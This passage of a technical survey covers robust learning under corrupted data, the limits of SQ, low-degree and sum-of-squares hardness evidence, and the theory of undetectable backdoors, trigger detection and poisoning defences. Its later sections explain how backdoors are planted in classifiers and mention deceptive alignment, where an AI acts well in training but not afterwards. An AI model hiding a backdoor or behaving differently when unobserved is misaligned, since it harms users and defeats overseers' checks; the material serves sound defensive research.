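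Another part of the proof concerns making learning more reliable. On clean data, the routine method is to split the sample, train a model on each part, and keep the model that does best on held-out examples. Blanc and colleagues show that this can fail under bounded contamination, because an adversary who sees all the data can coordinate its corruptions across the parts. They instead shuffle the data before splitting it, train a model on each part, and label each new input using a randomly chosen model.

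### Hiding a key in the training data

The equivalence breaks down when the learner only has to succeed for one known input distribution. If one-way functions exist, then for every constant r there is a class of functions on the hypercube, with uniform inputs, and a rate η such that

- an efficient algorithm learns the class to high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, but
- no efficient algorithm reaches even 51 per cent accuracy under bounded contamination at rate η/r.

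This construction divides the hypercube into two parts. On the larger part, the labels are the values of a pseudorandom function, so a learner can predict them only if it has the key. On the smaller part, the labels are the bits of a codeword from which the learner can compute the key. Each bit is the label of many different inputs, and only a few of the bits are 1s.

Suppose that the codeword part contains 1 per cent of all inputs, that 2 per cent of the codeword's bits are 1s, and that the code tolerates the loss of 10 per cent of its bits. An adversary with bounded contamination can relabel every 1 in the codeword part as 0, which changes 0.02 per cent of the data. The learner then receives a codeword of all 0s, whatever the true codeword was, and learns nothing about the key. It can guess correctly on the codeword part and half the time elsewhere, so its accuracy is about 50.5 per cent.

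Under malicious noise, the adversary cannot choose to remove those examples. The noise destroys only a tiny, random share of the copies of each bit. The adversary can add copies with the opposite label, but the learner can then tell that the bit is unreliable because many copies carry each label. The adversary can therefore erase the bit but not flip it. With 0.1 per cent of the data, it can contradict about a tenth of the codeword, which the code can tolerate. In this example, the learner withstands five times as much malicious noise as the chosen corruption needed to defeat it. Making 1s rarer increases the ratio.

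The erasures may leave several codewords that fit the data, so the decoder returns a short list. A randomness extractor turns a codeword and a short random seed into a nearly uniform key. The extractor is needed because a pseudorandom function is secure only with a random key, and codewords with few 1s are not uniformly random strings. The seed is short enough for the learner to try every possible seed with each codeword on the list. The learner keeps the key that best predicts the labels on the larger part.

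This class does not contradict the equivalence, because no efficient algorithm can learn it for every input distribution. If the inputs that reveal the 1s never occur, even a clean sample hides the key.

### Learners that ignore contradictory examples

The learner in this construction gains information from contradictions, because if the same input appears with both labels, at least one of the two examples must be corrupted. Many learners don't use this information. Blanc and colleagues say that a learner *ignores contradictory examples* if adding the pair (x, +1) and (x, −1) to its data never changes its output. Correlational SQ algorithms correspond to such learners, because the two examples cancel in every average of the label times a function of the input.

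For such learners, choosing which examples to corrupt helps the adversary by at most a factor of about two in the noise rate. If such a learner succeeds under malicious noise at rate η on a fixed distribution, then for any constant c < 1/2 an efficient learner exists for bounded contamination at rate cη, with almost the same error.

In the proof, a malicious adversary imitates one that chooses which examples to corrupt. To replace a clean example, it first adds a copy with the opposite label, which cancels the original, and then adds the false example it wants. Each replacement takes two corruptions instead of one, so with ten corruptions it can imitate an adversary that replaces any five examples.

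Blanc and colleagues also proved that the factor of two is tight if one-way functions exist. For any fraction κ above one half, some class has an efficient learner that ignores contradictions and reaches an error of order η under malicious noise at rate η. But no efficient algorithm for that class reaches 51 per cent accuracy under bounded contamination at rate κη.

The proof again hides a key, but the code no longer needs to have few 1s. Suppose η = 0.05, κ = 0.6 and the codeword part contains 5.5 per cent of the inputs. An adversary who can choose which 3 per cent of the data to corrupt can make half of the codeword examples contradict the other half, which takes 2.75 per cent of the data and leaves no information about the key. A malicious adversary can add false copies amounting to 5 per cent of the data, but the surviving true copies make up about 5.2 per cent, so they still outnumber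 the false ones overall.

The learner picks each bit at random, favouring the value that more examples support. It doesn't take a majority vote because the adversary could then flip a bit by adding just one more false copy than there are true ones. With the random choice, enough bits are correct for the learner to use the code to recover a short list of possible keys.

### What the choice of examples means for a defender

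An attacker who can only add new examples to a public data set is close to the malicious adversary. One who can choose existing entries to edit or delete has the power of bounded contamination, which alone can make an efficiently learnable class unlearnable for fast algorithms, even if this attacker corrupts far fewer examples than the first. Limiting which examples an attacker can reach may therefore protect a defender more than limiting the fraction of corrupted data, especially when a small part of the data contains information that appears nowhere else in it.

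Blanc and colleagues built their class for the proof and leave open whether any natural class behaves the same way. They also ask whether ignoring contradictions is the best strategy for all natural classes. If it is, choosing which examples to corrupt would make at most about a factor-of-two difference in practice.

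## How much lower bounds for restricted algorithms prove

No known reduction proves hardness for the error in estimating the mean of a corrupted Gaussian, or for the number of samples needed to estimate its covariance. The evidence for hardness consists of lower bounds for statistical query (SQ) algorithms, low-degree tests and sum-of-squares algorithms. These bounds do not rule out a fast algorithm of another type, and on several related problems other types of algorithm have done better than the corresponding bounds allow.

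### Statistical queries and low-degree tests

A statistical query can apply any function, but only to one sample at a time, while a low-degree test can combine samples, but only through a polynomial of limited degree. Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2020) proved in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent* that the two have nearly the same power on many problems of telling pure noise from data with a hidden signal.

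If an SQ algorithm solves such a problem with fewer than about 2^(k/2) queries, each about as precise as an average over N samples, then some polynomial of degree at most k² in about 12kN samples has an advantage above 1. In the other direction, if a polynomial of degree k has an advantage above 1, the usual method of bounding the SQ dimension cannot prove that more than about 2^O(k) queries are necessary. This does not guarantee that an SQ algorithm exists, and for some random constraint problems, SQ algorithms need many more samples than the SQ dimension suggests.

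The equivalence requires that no high-degree function of only k samples separates signal from noise. Planted clique, where the algorithm receives a single graph, violates this condition. The single query "does this graph contain a clique of size K?" solves the problem, because the SQ model does not count the time needed to evaluate a query. Low-degree polynomials, however, fail when K is well below √M, where M is the number of vertices.

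Adding noise to the data usually restores the condition. If each coordinate has probability ρ of being replaced by a fresh random value, the advantage of these high-degree functions is multiplied by (1 − ρ)^(k²). With 1,000 samples and ρ = 0.05, k has to be about 68, ignoring constants. The theorem then matches SQ algorithms that use at most 17 billion queries with polynomials of degree up to 4,624. For Gaussians that differ only in their means, the degree is proportional to k instead of k², and no noise is needed.

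Because of this equivalence, an SQ bound and a low-degree bound for the same problem are not independent evidence. For regression with adaptively corrupted responses, for example, Diakonikolas and colleagues derived their low-degree bound from their SQ bound.

### Sum-of-squares algorithms

A degree-D sum-of-squares algorithm searches for numbers that could be the averages of all products of up to D coordinates of a hidden direction. The numbers must fit the data and give the square of every polynomial a nonnegative average. A semidefinite program can search for them in about d^O(D) time.

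If no such table exists, the data have no hidden direction. To prove a lower bound, researchers show that a table exists even for purely Gaussian data, so the algorithm cannot rule out a hidden direction even when there is none. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* does this using pseudo-calibration. Bounds proved this way imply low-degree bounds and, through the equivalence, SQ bounds. The sample counts nearly match those in the SQ bounds.

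The sum-of-squares bound holds only for degrees that grow more slowly than √(log d / log log d), which is about 2 for a million coordinates. It therefore rules out running times only up to slightly above polynomial, whereas the SQ bound shows that SQ algorithms need a number of queries exponential in a power of d.

### Agreement with the reductions

For halfspaces with corrupted labels and Gaussian inputs, the Learning with Errors (LWE) reduction gives the same exponent as the SQ bound, up to logarithmic factors. This strongly supports the SQ prediction, because the reduction applies to every algorithm.

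Reductions from LWE exist for hidden-direction problems in which the data along the secret direction are essentially a mixture of narrow Gaussians. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* notes that none is known for other distributions, including those used for robust mean and covariance estimation, and that LWE may be the wrong starting point for them.

For estimating k-sparse means, the planted clique and SQ lower bounds are both about k² samples. This agreement is weaker evidence of hardness than two independent bounds would be, because much of the evidence for the planted clique conjecture is that the same restricted algorithms fail on the planted clique problem.

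### Parity without noise

A parity function adds up a secret subset of the input bits modulo 2. Suppose that the inputs have three random bits and the label is the sum of the first and third, so the secret is s = (1, 0, 1). Three examples give three equations:

- Input 110 has label 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1.
- Input 011 has label 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1.
- Input 111 has label 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Adding the first equation to the third gives s₃ = 1, and the other two then give s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. This is Gaussian elimination, which takes time polynomial in the number of bits.

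An SQ learner could instead guess a subset and query how often its parity matches the label. The parity of the first two bits matches on four of the eight inputs, which is no better than chance. Every other wrong guess also matches on four, so the learner cannot tell from the answer whether a guess was close. With three bits there are seven subsets to try, but with 100 bits there are about 10^30. At a tolerance of 0.01, a query of any form can rule out at most 10,000 of them, so the learner needs about 10^26 queries. Gaussian elimination needs only slightly more than 100 examples.

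As with LWE, errors in the labels can make Gaussian elimination fail. With d = 1,000 bits and 5 per cent of labels wrong, the chance that 1,000 random examples are all correct is about 5 × 10⁻²³. If only 0.1 per cent are wrong, the chance is 37 per cent, and the learner can try again with new examples. The noise rate therefore has to be well above 1/d to defeat this method.

### Hidden directions without noise

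For many years, Gaussian elimination was the only standard example of a fast algorithm that beat both low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik, Song and colleagues, 2021) gave another. In the simplest version of its problem, every d-dimensional sample has a coordinate of exactly +1 or −1 along a secret direction and is standard Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. The values ±1 match the first three moments of a Gaussian, so low-degree tests need about d² samples. The sum-of-squares bound known at the time was about d^1.5 samples, while the paper's algorithm needs d + 1.

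1. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, and the learner can compute its coefficients.
2. The samples' coordinates along the secret direction satisfy the same relation. These coordinates are all ±1, so they form a solution in small whole numbers.
3. The learner looks for this solution with the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm, a fast method of lattice basis reduction that finds fairly short vectors in a lattice. The coefficients are effectively random real numbers, so any unrelated whole-number solution is almost certain to involve enormous numbers.
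4. Once the learner knows the signs, it can find the direction by solving ordinary linear equations.

Finding the direction this way takes 101 samples in 100 dimensions, while low-degree tests need about 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can reliably find it from 99 samples.

The method fails if the coordinates are only approximately ±1, because the relation in step 2 then no longer holds exactly. A similar algorithm in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* tolerates only errors that are exponentially small in d. Larger noise, of order 1/d^c for a constant c, turns one of the problems that Zadik and colleagues solve into a version of continuous LWE, which no fast algorithm can solve if standard lattice problems are hard for quantum computers.

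Gaussian elimination and lattice basis reduction both solve exact equations that combine about d individual samples. Averages do not reveal these equations, and small errors in the samples can change the whole solution. In the hard cases for estimating a Gaussian mean from corrupted data, the data vary continuously along the hidden direction, so there is no whole-number relation to find.

### The low-degree conjecture

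These examples suggested that low-degree bounds might be reliable for noisy problems. Samuel Hopkins made this idea precise in his 2018 thesis, in what became known as the low-degree conjecture. In the conjecture's simplest form, an algorithm receives a graph with n vertices and must decide whether it is random, with a fair coin toss for each possible edge, or contains a hidden structure. The distribution of structured graphs must stay the same when the vertices are relabelled, so an algorithm cannot look for the structure in a known place. Noise then gives each entry in the graph's table of connections a fixed probability ρ of being replaced by a fresh coin toss.

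The conjecture has two versions:

- The polynomial-time version is that if polynomials of degree up to (log n)^(1+c), for some c > 0, have only a bounded advantage, then no polynomial-time test works reliably after the noise.
- The general version is that if this holds up to degree D, then no test works in time n^(D/polylog(n)), where polylog(n) is some power of log n.

Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues disproved the general version of the low-degree conjecture in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025). Polynomials of degree up to n^(1−O(ρ)) have no advantage at all on their structured graphs, yet a test recognises these graphs in time n^O(log n), far less than the general version would require. This does not disprove the polynomial-time version, because n^O(log n) is slightly more than polynomial.

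Their construction hides the values of a polynomial over a finite field. About n/2 columns each store an input and the polynomial's value there, using 2 log₂ n bits. Any small set of entries looks like coin tosses. The test tries every choice of rows that could hold these bits, and for each choice it runs a decoder that can find the polynomial even if many columns are wrong. With a million vertices, each column has 40 relevant bits, so noise at ρ = 0.01 leaves about 67 per cent of the columns intact.

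Buhai and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time test for a version with rectangular tables, which Hopkins's conjecture did not cover. In another example, computing a matrix's largest eigenvalue detects a signal that polynomials of degree up to about n^(1/3) miss. The conjecture does not cover this example either, because the matrix's entries are not independent in the purely random case. But the example contradicts a common belief that polynomials of degree about log n can do whatever such eigenvalue methods can.

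Mao disproved the polynomial-time version in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (July 2026). For any fixed r ≥ 3, the paper constructs graphs on which polynomials of degree up to order (log n)^(r−1) have no advantage. A test can still recognise these graphs in about n² steps, which is proportional to the size of the input, if ρ is below a small constant that depends on r. Mao developed the construction and proof with help from ChatGPT and reports having checked every step independently.

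In Mao's graphs, each vertex has a secret point, and a low-degree polynomial modulo 2 of two vertices' points determines whether they are connected. The test has three steps:

1. Choose a number of "anchor" vertices proportional to log n, and about √n other vertices. For each of the others, write its connections to the anchors as a column of bits.
2. Extend each column with the products of small groups of its bits.
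3. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether some of the extended columns add up to zero modulo 2.

In a random graph, almost certainly no nontrivial combination of columns adds up to zero. In a structured graph, the columns that the noise leaves intact outnumber the dimensions of the space they lie in, so some nontrivial combination of them must add up to zero, and the damaged columns cannot remove it.

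Some algebraic methods tolerate noise. Learning a parity of d bits by Gaussian elimination requires about d examples, all of them correct, but the tests of Buhai and Mao use columns with only about log n relevant bits, so enough columns remain error-free at a small constant noise rate.

*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives another noisy problem that a polynomial-time algorithm solves even though low-degree bounds suggest it is exponentially hard. But the problem lacks the symmetry that the conjecture requires. A 2026 result by He Jia and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan, which Mao cites, is closer to robust learning. It shows that low-degree bounds also wrongly predict hardness for robust subspace recovery, where the learner looks for a low-dimensional subspace in contaminated data.

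### What the bounds still support

According to *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, researchers also use the term "low-degree conjecture" loosely for the belief that low-degree bounds predict hardness for some class of problems. The counterexamples do not refute this belief, but they make it harder to say which problems belong to the class. Mao suggests excluding problems with algebraic structure that remains detectable after noise, but leaves open how to define such structure.

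Buhai and colleagues argue that for problems such as planted clique, decades of failed attempts to find an efficient algorithm may be as strong evidence of hardness as any. For new and little-studied problems, they recommend significant caution in relying on low-degree bounds alone.

None of the counterexamples gives a faster algorithm for estimating the mean or covariance of a corrupted Gaussian. The lower bounds for those problems show that low-degree tests, filters and other methods based on averages cannot do much better than known algorithms. Whether this holds for every fast algorithm is unproven. The conjecture that it does has less support than the corresponding claim for halfspaces, where the assumed hardness of LWE provides separate evidence.

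The table compares the types of evidence for computational hardness.

| Evidence | Algorithms covered | Unproved assumption | Known failure or limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQ lower bounds | Those that see only approximate averages | None | Gaussian elimination learns noiseless parities |
| Low-degree lower bounds | Polynomials of the samples up to a given degree | None | Mao's rank test succeeds despite noise |
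| Sum-of-squares lower bounds | Semidefinite programs up to a given degree | None | Lattice basis reduction finds noiseless hidden directions with d + 1 samples |
| Reductions from NP-hard problems | Polynomial-time learners that return a halfspace or the sign of a constant-degree polynomial | P ≠ NP | They do not cover learners with other outputs |
| Reductions from random XOR constraints | All polynomial-time algorithms | Random constraints are hard to tell from nearly satisfiable ones | An earlier, more general assumption of this type proved false |
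| Reductions from LWE | All algorithms within the stated running time | LWE is hard | They are not known for Gaussian mean or covariance estimation |
| Reductions from planted clique | All polynomial-time algorithms | A version that leaks some information about the clique is hard | They say little about algorithms slightly slower than polynomial time |
| Reductions from small-set expansion | Polynomial-time checks of moments or resilience | The expansion problem is NP-hard | Covering every mean estimator takes a stronger assumption |
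| Reductions from one-way functions | All polynomial-time algorithms | One-way functions exist | The hard classes are artificial |

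## The hardness of inspecting a finished model for a backdoor

A bank that lacks the computers or the expertise to train a loan classifier may pay another firm to do it. The bank can measure the classifier's error on applications it has set aside, but this would not reveal a backdoor that responds only to specially altered applications. The seller could then charge applicants for advice on which digits of the loan amount to change to get approved. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives this example and proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some kinds of model no efficient test of the finished model can find such a backdoor.

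### Black-box and white-box undetectability

The definition starts from an honest training algorithm, which the customer expects the seller to run. The attacker runs a different algorithm that returns a model and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can change any input slightly so that the model gives it the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can tell the attacker's models from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. There are two main versions:

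- Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only query the model on inputs of their choice.
- White-box undetectability covers tests that see the complete model, including every weight.

A weaker version covers tests that use only averages over the data, much as a statistical query (SQ) algorithm does. A bank that measures only the error rate runs such a test.

### A black-box undetectable backdoor for any model

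If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Finding an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original would require forging a signature. The two models therefore have almost the same error rate.

Even a defender with the full weights cannot efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor. However, this defender may be able to see that part of the model checks signatures, so the theorem does not guarantee white-box undetectability.

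The backdoor is also hard to copy, because seeing altered inputs does not help someone who lacks the key produce new ones. Further training may not remove it either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can turn any network into one about three times as large that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent does not change.

### White-box undetectable backdoors

The white-box results cover networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. One example is random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. This method has a white-box undetectable backdoor if standard lattice problems are hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers. The result holds for every data distribution and every efficient way of training the output layer, as long as no input ends up extremely close to the decision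 boundary. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for random ReLU networks, assuming that sparse PCA is hard.

For random Fourier features, the attacker needs to change only about d^(1/c) coordinates of an input, for any constant c, and the change has length 2·d^(1/(2c)). With d = 10,000 and c = 4, that is 10 coordinates and a length of about 6. But the proof then relies on a lattice problem in only 10 dimensions, which a computer can solve easily. For the proof to rely on a lattice problem in 500 dimensions, the attacker would have to change about 500 coordinates, and the change would have a length of about 45. The theorem therefore guarantees very subtle changes only when d is very large.

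The guarantee still holds if the defender sees the training data. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that determine the hidden weights. The training set contains no false examples, so the contamination rate η is 0.

Showing the defender the random numbers used in training does not help, because no efficient test can distinguish tampered numbers from honestly generated ones. A proof that the seller ran the right algorithm on the right data is enough only if it also shows that the random numbers were generated honestly. The customer could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. A defender who retrains with fresh random numbers also avoids this backdoor.

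### The same hidden directions as in robust learning

Several lower bounds for robust learning rest on the same assumptions as the backdoor results, or on variants of them. Detecting the backdoor in random Fourier features and learning halfspaces with corrupted labels are both hard if continuous Learning with Errors (continuous LWE) is hard. The planted clique conjecture supports the hardness of detecting the ReLU backdoor, and a variant of it supports the lower bound on the number of samples needed to robustly estimate sparse means.

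The problems themselves are also closely related. In an honest model with random Fourier features, each hidden unit's weights are a sample from a standard Gaussian, but in a backdoored model they are a sample from a hidden-direction distribution whose secret direction is the attacker's key. A defender who inspects the weights is therefore looking for a secret direction in Gaussian-looking data, with one sample per hidden unit. Goldwasser and colleagues note that, even before the lattice reduction existed, the 2017 SQ lower bounds of Diakonikolas and colleagues were evidence that closely related problems are hard.

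An attacker who chooses a model's weights can use the continuous LWE distribution directly, but one who corrupts data must keep the data within η of a clean Gaussian, and no reduction from LWE is known for that case. The evidence that backdoors in these networks are undetectable is therefore stronger than the evidence that estimating a corrupted Gaussian mean is hard.

These backdoors would also defeat efficient tests of robustness. Suppose that a training algorithm produced only robust models, meaning models that can't be misled by a small change to an input. If this algorithm had an undetectable backdoor, an attacker could produce models that can be misled on every input by some small change, and no efficient test could distinguish them from the robust ones.

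The white-box construction has two main limitations. First, anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker's change can apply the same change to other inputs. Second, engineers usually train the hidden layers by gradient descent, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can survive that training.

### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to judge the model as a whole. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who checks each input as it arrives and has to say whether it is a trigger. They describe the task as a game over a class of functions that label inputs 0 or 1:

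1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the class. It must differ from f at x\*, but on at most a fraction b of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f\* with x\*. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw more inputs from D, and must say which case it is.

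The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose that every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x\*, it could make f output 1 at x\* and f\* output 1 at another random input. Whether the defender received f or f\*, it would see a function that outputs 1 at one random input, together with an unrelated random input to check. No defender could tell f from f\* this way, although the class has a VC dimension of only 1.

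With unlimited computation, the defender's smallest possible chance of losing is proportional to b times the VC dimension V, up to a maximum of 1/2. The defender can therefore win almost every time if b is much smaller than 1/V, using the following method:

1. Draw about 1/(5b) inputs and label them with the received function. Even if this is f\*, the chance that the sample includes an input on which f\* and f differ is at most about 1/5.
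2. Use a learning algorithm to predict the label of the suspect input from this sample.
3. Repeat with new samples and take a majority vote. Raise the alarm if the vote differs from the label that the received function gives.

For halfspaces in 100 dimensions, V is 101. If b is 10⁻⁵, each sample has about 20,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the defender wins at least 98 per cent of the time.

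The method fails when b reaches about 1/V, as does every other method. The attacker can take V inputs that the class can label in every possible way, give them random labels, and then flip the label of x\*. The labels have the same distribution after the flip as before, so the defender can only guess.

### Learning is enough for defence, but not always necessary

The prediction algorithm behind the general theorem takes exponential time, but if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from clean examples, the defender can use it instead. Christiano and colleagues conclude that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable, meaning a polynomial-time defender can win with any desired probability below 1 if b is small enough. The required b may shrink like a fixed power of 1/d and of the allowed failure probability.

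Halfspaces are an example, because linear programming learns them from clean labels. Learning halfspaces from corrupted labels (agnostic learning) is hard in general, but that hardness does not carry over to this game. Labelling a sample with f\* is the same as corrupting a fraction b of the labels of f, and b is so small that most samples contain no corrupted label.

Defence can also be easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues construct an efficiently defendable class that no efficient algorithm can learn. The class is artificial, however, and their proof assumes that all programs can look up values of a shared random function. Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. If inputs are uniform on the hypercube, the defender only has to check how many tests the tree applies to the suspect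 input.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and b is 2⁻⁴⁰. If x\* reaches a leaf after k questions in the original tree and k′ in the backdoored one, at least a fraction 2^−(k+k′) of all inputs reach the same two leaves, and the trees disagree on all of them. So k + k′ is at least 40, and one of the two leaves is at depth 20 or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. A defender who raises the alarm whenever an input reaches depth 20 is therefore right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, without learning anything about the rest of the tree.

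### Obfuscated circuits

Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible for classes as rich as polynomial-size Boolean circuits, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit without changing its behaviour, so that no efficient algorithm can determine which of two equivalent circuits it started from. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed one from well-studied assumptions in 2021.

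In the hard case, the backdoored circuit differs from the original on only one input. Even when the defender is given that input and the circuit's full description, no polynomial-time method detects the backdoor noticeably better than a coin toss.

This is an information-computation gap. A circuit with 100 input bits and a million-bit description belongs to a class with VC dimension at most a million, and b is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so by the general theorem a defender with unlimited time would lose with probability only about 10⁻²³. It is an open question whether efficient defence is possible for circuits of logarithmic depth, which are also believed to be hard to learn.

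Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training but not when it detects that training is over. They note that the analogy is imperfect, because a deceptive model need not use a randomly chosen trigger. A defender may also know how the deceptive model was produced. In the circuit construction, a defender with the secret key used to build the circuit could easily recognise the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process and data might similarly help against a deceptive model.

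### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to make a model safe without knowing whether it has a backdoor. One option is to make several copies of each input, add different random noise to each copy, and average the model's outputs. The 2022 paper proves that this limits how much a small change to an input can affect the output, but too much noise makes the model inaccurate.

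Suppose d is 10,000, outputs lie between −1 and 1, and the true function changes by at most 0.001 per unit of distance. If smoothing may raise the average error from 0.05 to 0.15, the theorem guarantees that a change to the input shorter than about 0.03 moves the output by at most 0.25. The backdoor in random Fourier features uses changes longer than 2, which this guarantee does not cover. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can also choose larger changes.

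Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, instead query the model at inputs spread over the whole distribution. They aim to produce outputs that match those of a clean reference model, up to a small error or a tiny probability of failure. The reference model depends only on the true data distribution, so the outputs should be nearly the same whatever the attacker did. The defender only needs to query the received model, so hiding the backdoor in the weights does not help the attacker.

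The received model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with correctly labelled random examples. The only security assumption is that the true data has inputs from a known distribution and labels close to a function of a known, simple type. The attacker may choose the model and the input under attack, but not the data distribution. In the trigger-detection game, the attacker instead chooses the distribution, and the input is drawn at random.

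The methods cover three types of true label.

| True labels are close to | Inputs | Output of the method | Advantage over learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function | Uniform on the hypercube | A clean model | Polynomial time for some functions that no known polynomial-time algorithm learns from random examples |
| A linear function | Uniform on a bounded convex set | A label for one input | The number of queries does not depend on d, while learning takes about d examples |
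| A polynomial of degree q | Uniform on a bounded convex set | A label for one input | The number of queries grows like q, while learning takes d^Ω(q) examples |

Every function on the hypercube is a weighted sum of products of coordinates. A function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has absolute value at least some threshold τ. Functions of a few coordinates and shallow decision trees are examples. If the true function is Fourier-heavy and the received model's average squared error is below a small multiple of τ², the model must have a large weight on each product that appears in the true function. The defender can find these products by querying the model, then discard the model and estimate the weights from clean examples, so the attacker has no influence on the result.

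For functions of degree log₂ d with d = 1,024, the standard algorithm for learning from random examples takes about 10³⁰ steps, ignoring constants. With access to a suspect model, the defender can solve the problem in polynomial time by choosing which inputs to query. This works only if the model's error rate is of order 1/d², about one in a million, and the defender needs at least about a million correctly labelled examples to check that.

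For linear labels, the defender picks two random points on a line through the suspect input and extrapolates from the model's outputs at those points. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed, so the attacker cannot have corrupted the model on most of the points the defender might query, and the median of many repeated estimates is reliable.

Extrapolation magnifies the model's errors by a factor of order d. When d is 1,000, the basic theorem guarantees an error of at most 1 at the suspect input only if the model is within 1/20,000 of the true label on most inputs. If the true labels contain only benign noise and the defender has clean labelled examples, a refined method reduces the factor from d to d^0.9, or from 1,000 to about 500, ignoring constants. The refined method also prevents the attacker from shifting the average output. For polynomials the factor is of order (dq²)^q,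 which is 16 million for d = 1,000 and q = 2.

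## What changes when the defender holds the training set

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 100,000 emails, and an attacker has put a hidden character into 1,000 spam emails and labelled them "not spam". The filter learns to let through any email with that character. A defender who holds the emails as well as the finished filter can attempt four tasks:

- detect that the data are poisoned
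- find the 1,000 poisoned emails
- reconstruct the trigger rule, which decides whether an input sets off the backdoor (here, "contains the hidden character")
- train a filter that ignores the character.

Detecting poisoning, identifying the poisoned emails, and training a safe filter are different tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. A defender may know that some emails are poisoned without knowing which ones, or may train a safe filter without finding any of the poisoned emails.

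### Retraining from scratch

A defender who holds the data can remove the undetectable backdoor in random Fourier features by redrawing the hidden weights at random and retraining. The defender does not need to test for a backdoor, so the computational hardness of such tests is not an obstacle. Retraining only the output layer is not enough, because the backdoor works with every efficient method of training that layer.

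In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues call this option trivial, so they require backdoor removal to use far fewer resources than training a new model. The hardness of inspecting weights matters mainly to defenders who lack the data, expertise or computing power to train their own model.

Retraining on the same poisoned data does not help, because honest training on it produces the same backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) poisoned 1.5 per cent of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. The resulting model correctly classified 86.6 per cent of ordinary test images but only 19.9 per cent of images with the trigger.

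A low contamination rate η does not protect the defender. Manoj and Blum proved in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs can be independent of the size of the clean data set. Ignoring constants, about 1,000 poisoned examples are enough for an attack on halfspaces in 100 dimensions to work 90 per cent of the time, whether there are a hundred thousand clean examples or a billion.

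Manoj and Blum's proof assumes that the learner returns a function that fits all the training data, and that the clean inputs leave some directions unused. The attacker adds a vector in an unused direction to each poisoned input, and a halfspace can then fit both the clean and the poisoned data. They call the number of such irrelevant patterns that a function class can fit on top of the true function its *memorisation capacity*. Their attack is possible exactly when this capacity, counted over the changes the attacker may make, is at least 1. The capacity is 0 for halfspaces through the origin when the clean inputs fill a convex region.

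### Installing a trigger rule is learning it

A defender who knows that the trigger is a single character can easily block it. A trigger rule based on writing style is harder to defend against, because the attacker can write a new trigger for every one the defender blocks, so the defender needs the rule itself. In the preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether poisoning can install a rule that no efficient defender can reconstruct.

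Let V(x) be 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Kaneko calls a training procedure *poisoning-based* if information about V enters it only through labels. The procedure receives examples (x, V(x)), with each x drawn independently from a distribution D. Its architecture, starting weights and random numbers do not depend on V. The attacker may choose D based on V, so triggers can be common in D. Installation succeeds if the model gives the attacker's response to all but a fraction ε of triggers and to at most a fraction ε of other inputs.

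Kaneko's lemma is that every efficient procedure of this kind is also an efficient learner for V. The proof is short:

1. Run the procedure on a sample of examples labelled by V. It returns a model.
2. To predict V(x) for a new input x, run the model on x and check whether it gives the attacker's response.
3. If installation succeeded, this prediction is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
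4. Each step takes polynomial time, and all the information about V came from the labelled sample. The whole process is therefore an efficient learner.

An efficient poisoning attack can install V only if some efficient algorithm can learn V. In that case, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can approximate V equally well by running the attacker's procedure.

A secret key does not help the attacker. If the key is part of the model's input, for example in a system prompt, a defender with full access can read it. Otherwise the key can influence the weights only through the labels, and the lemma applies. The lemma does not apply to the obfuscated circuits of Christiano and colleagues, because the attacker writes the function directly and no training procedure has to learn it.

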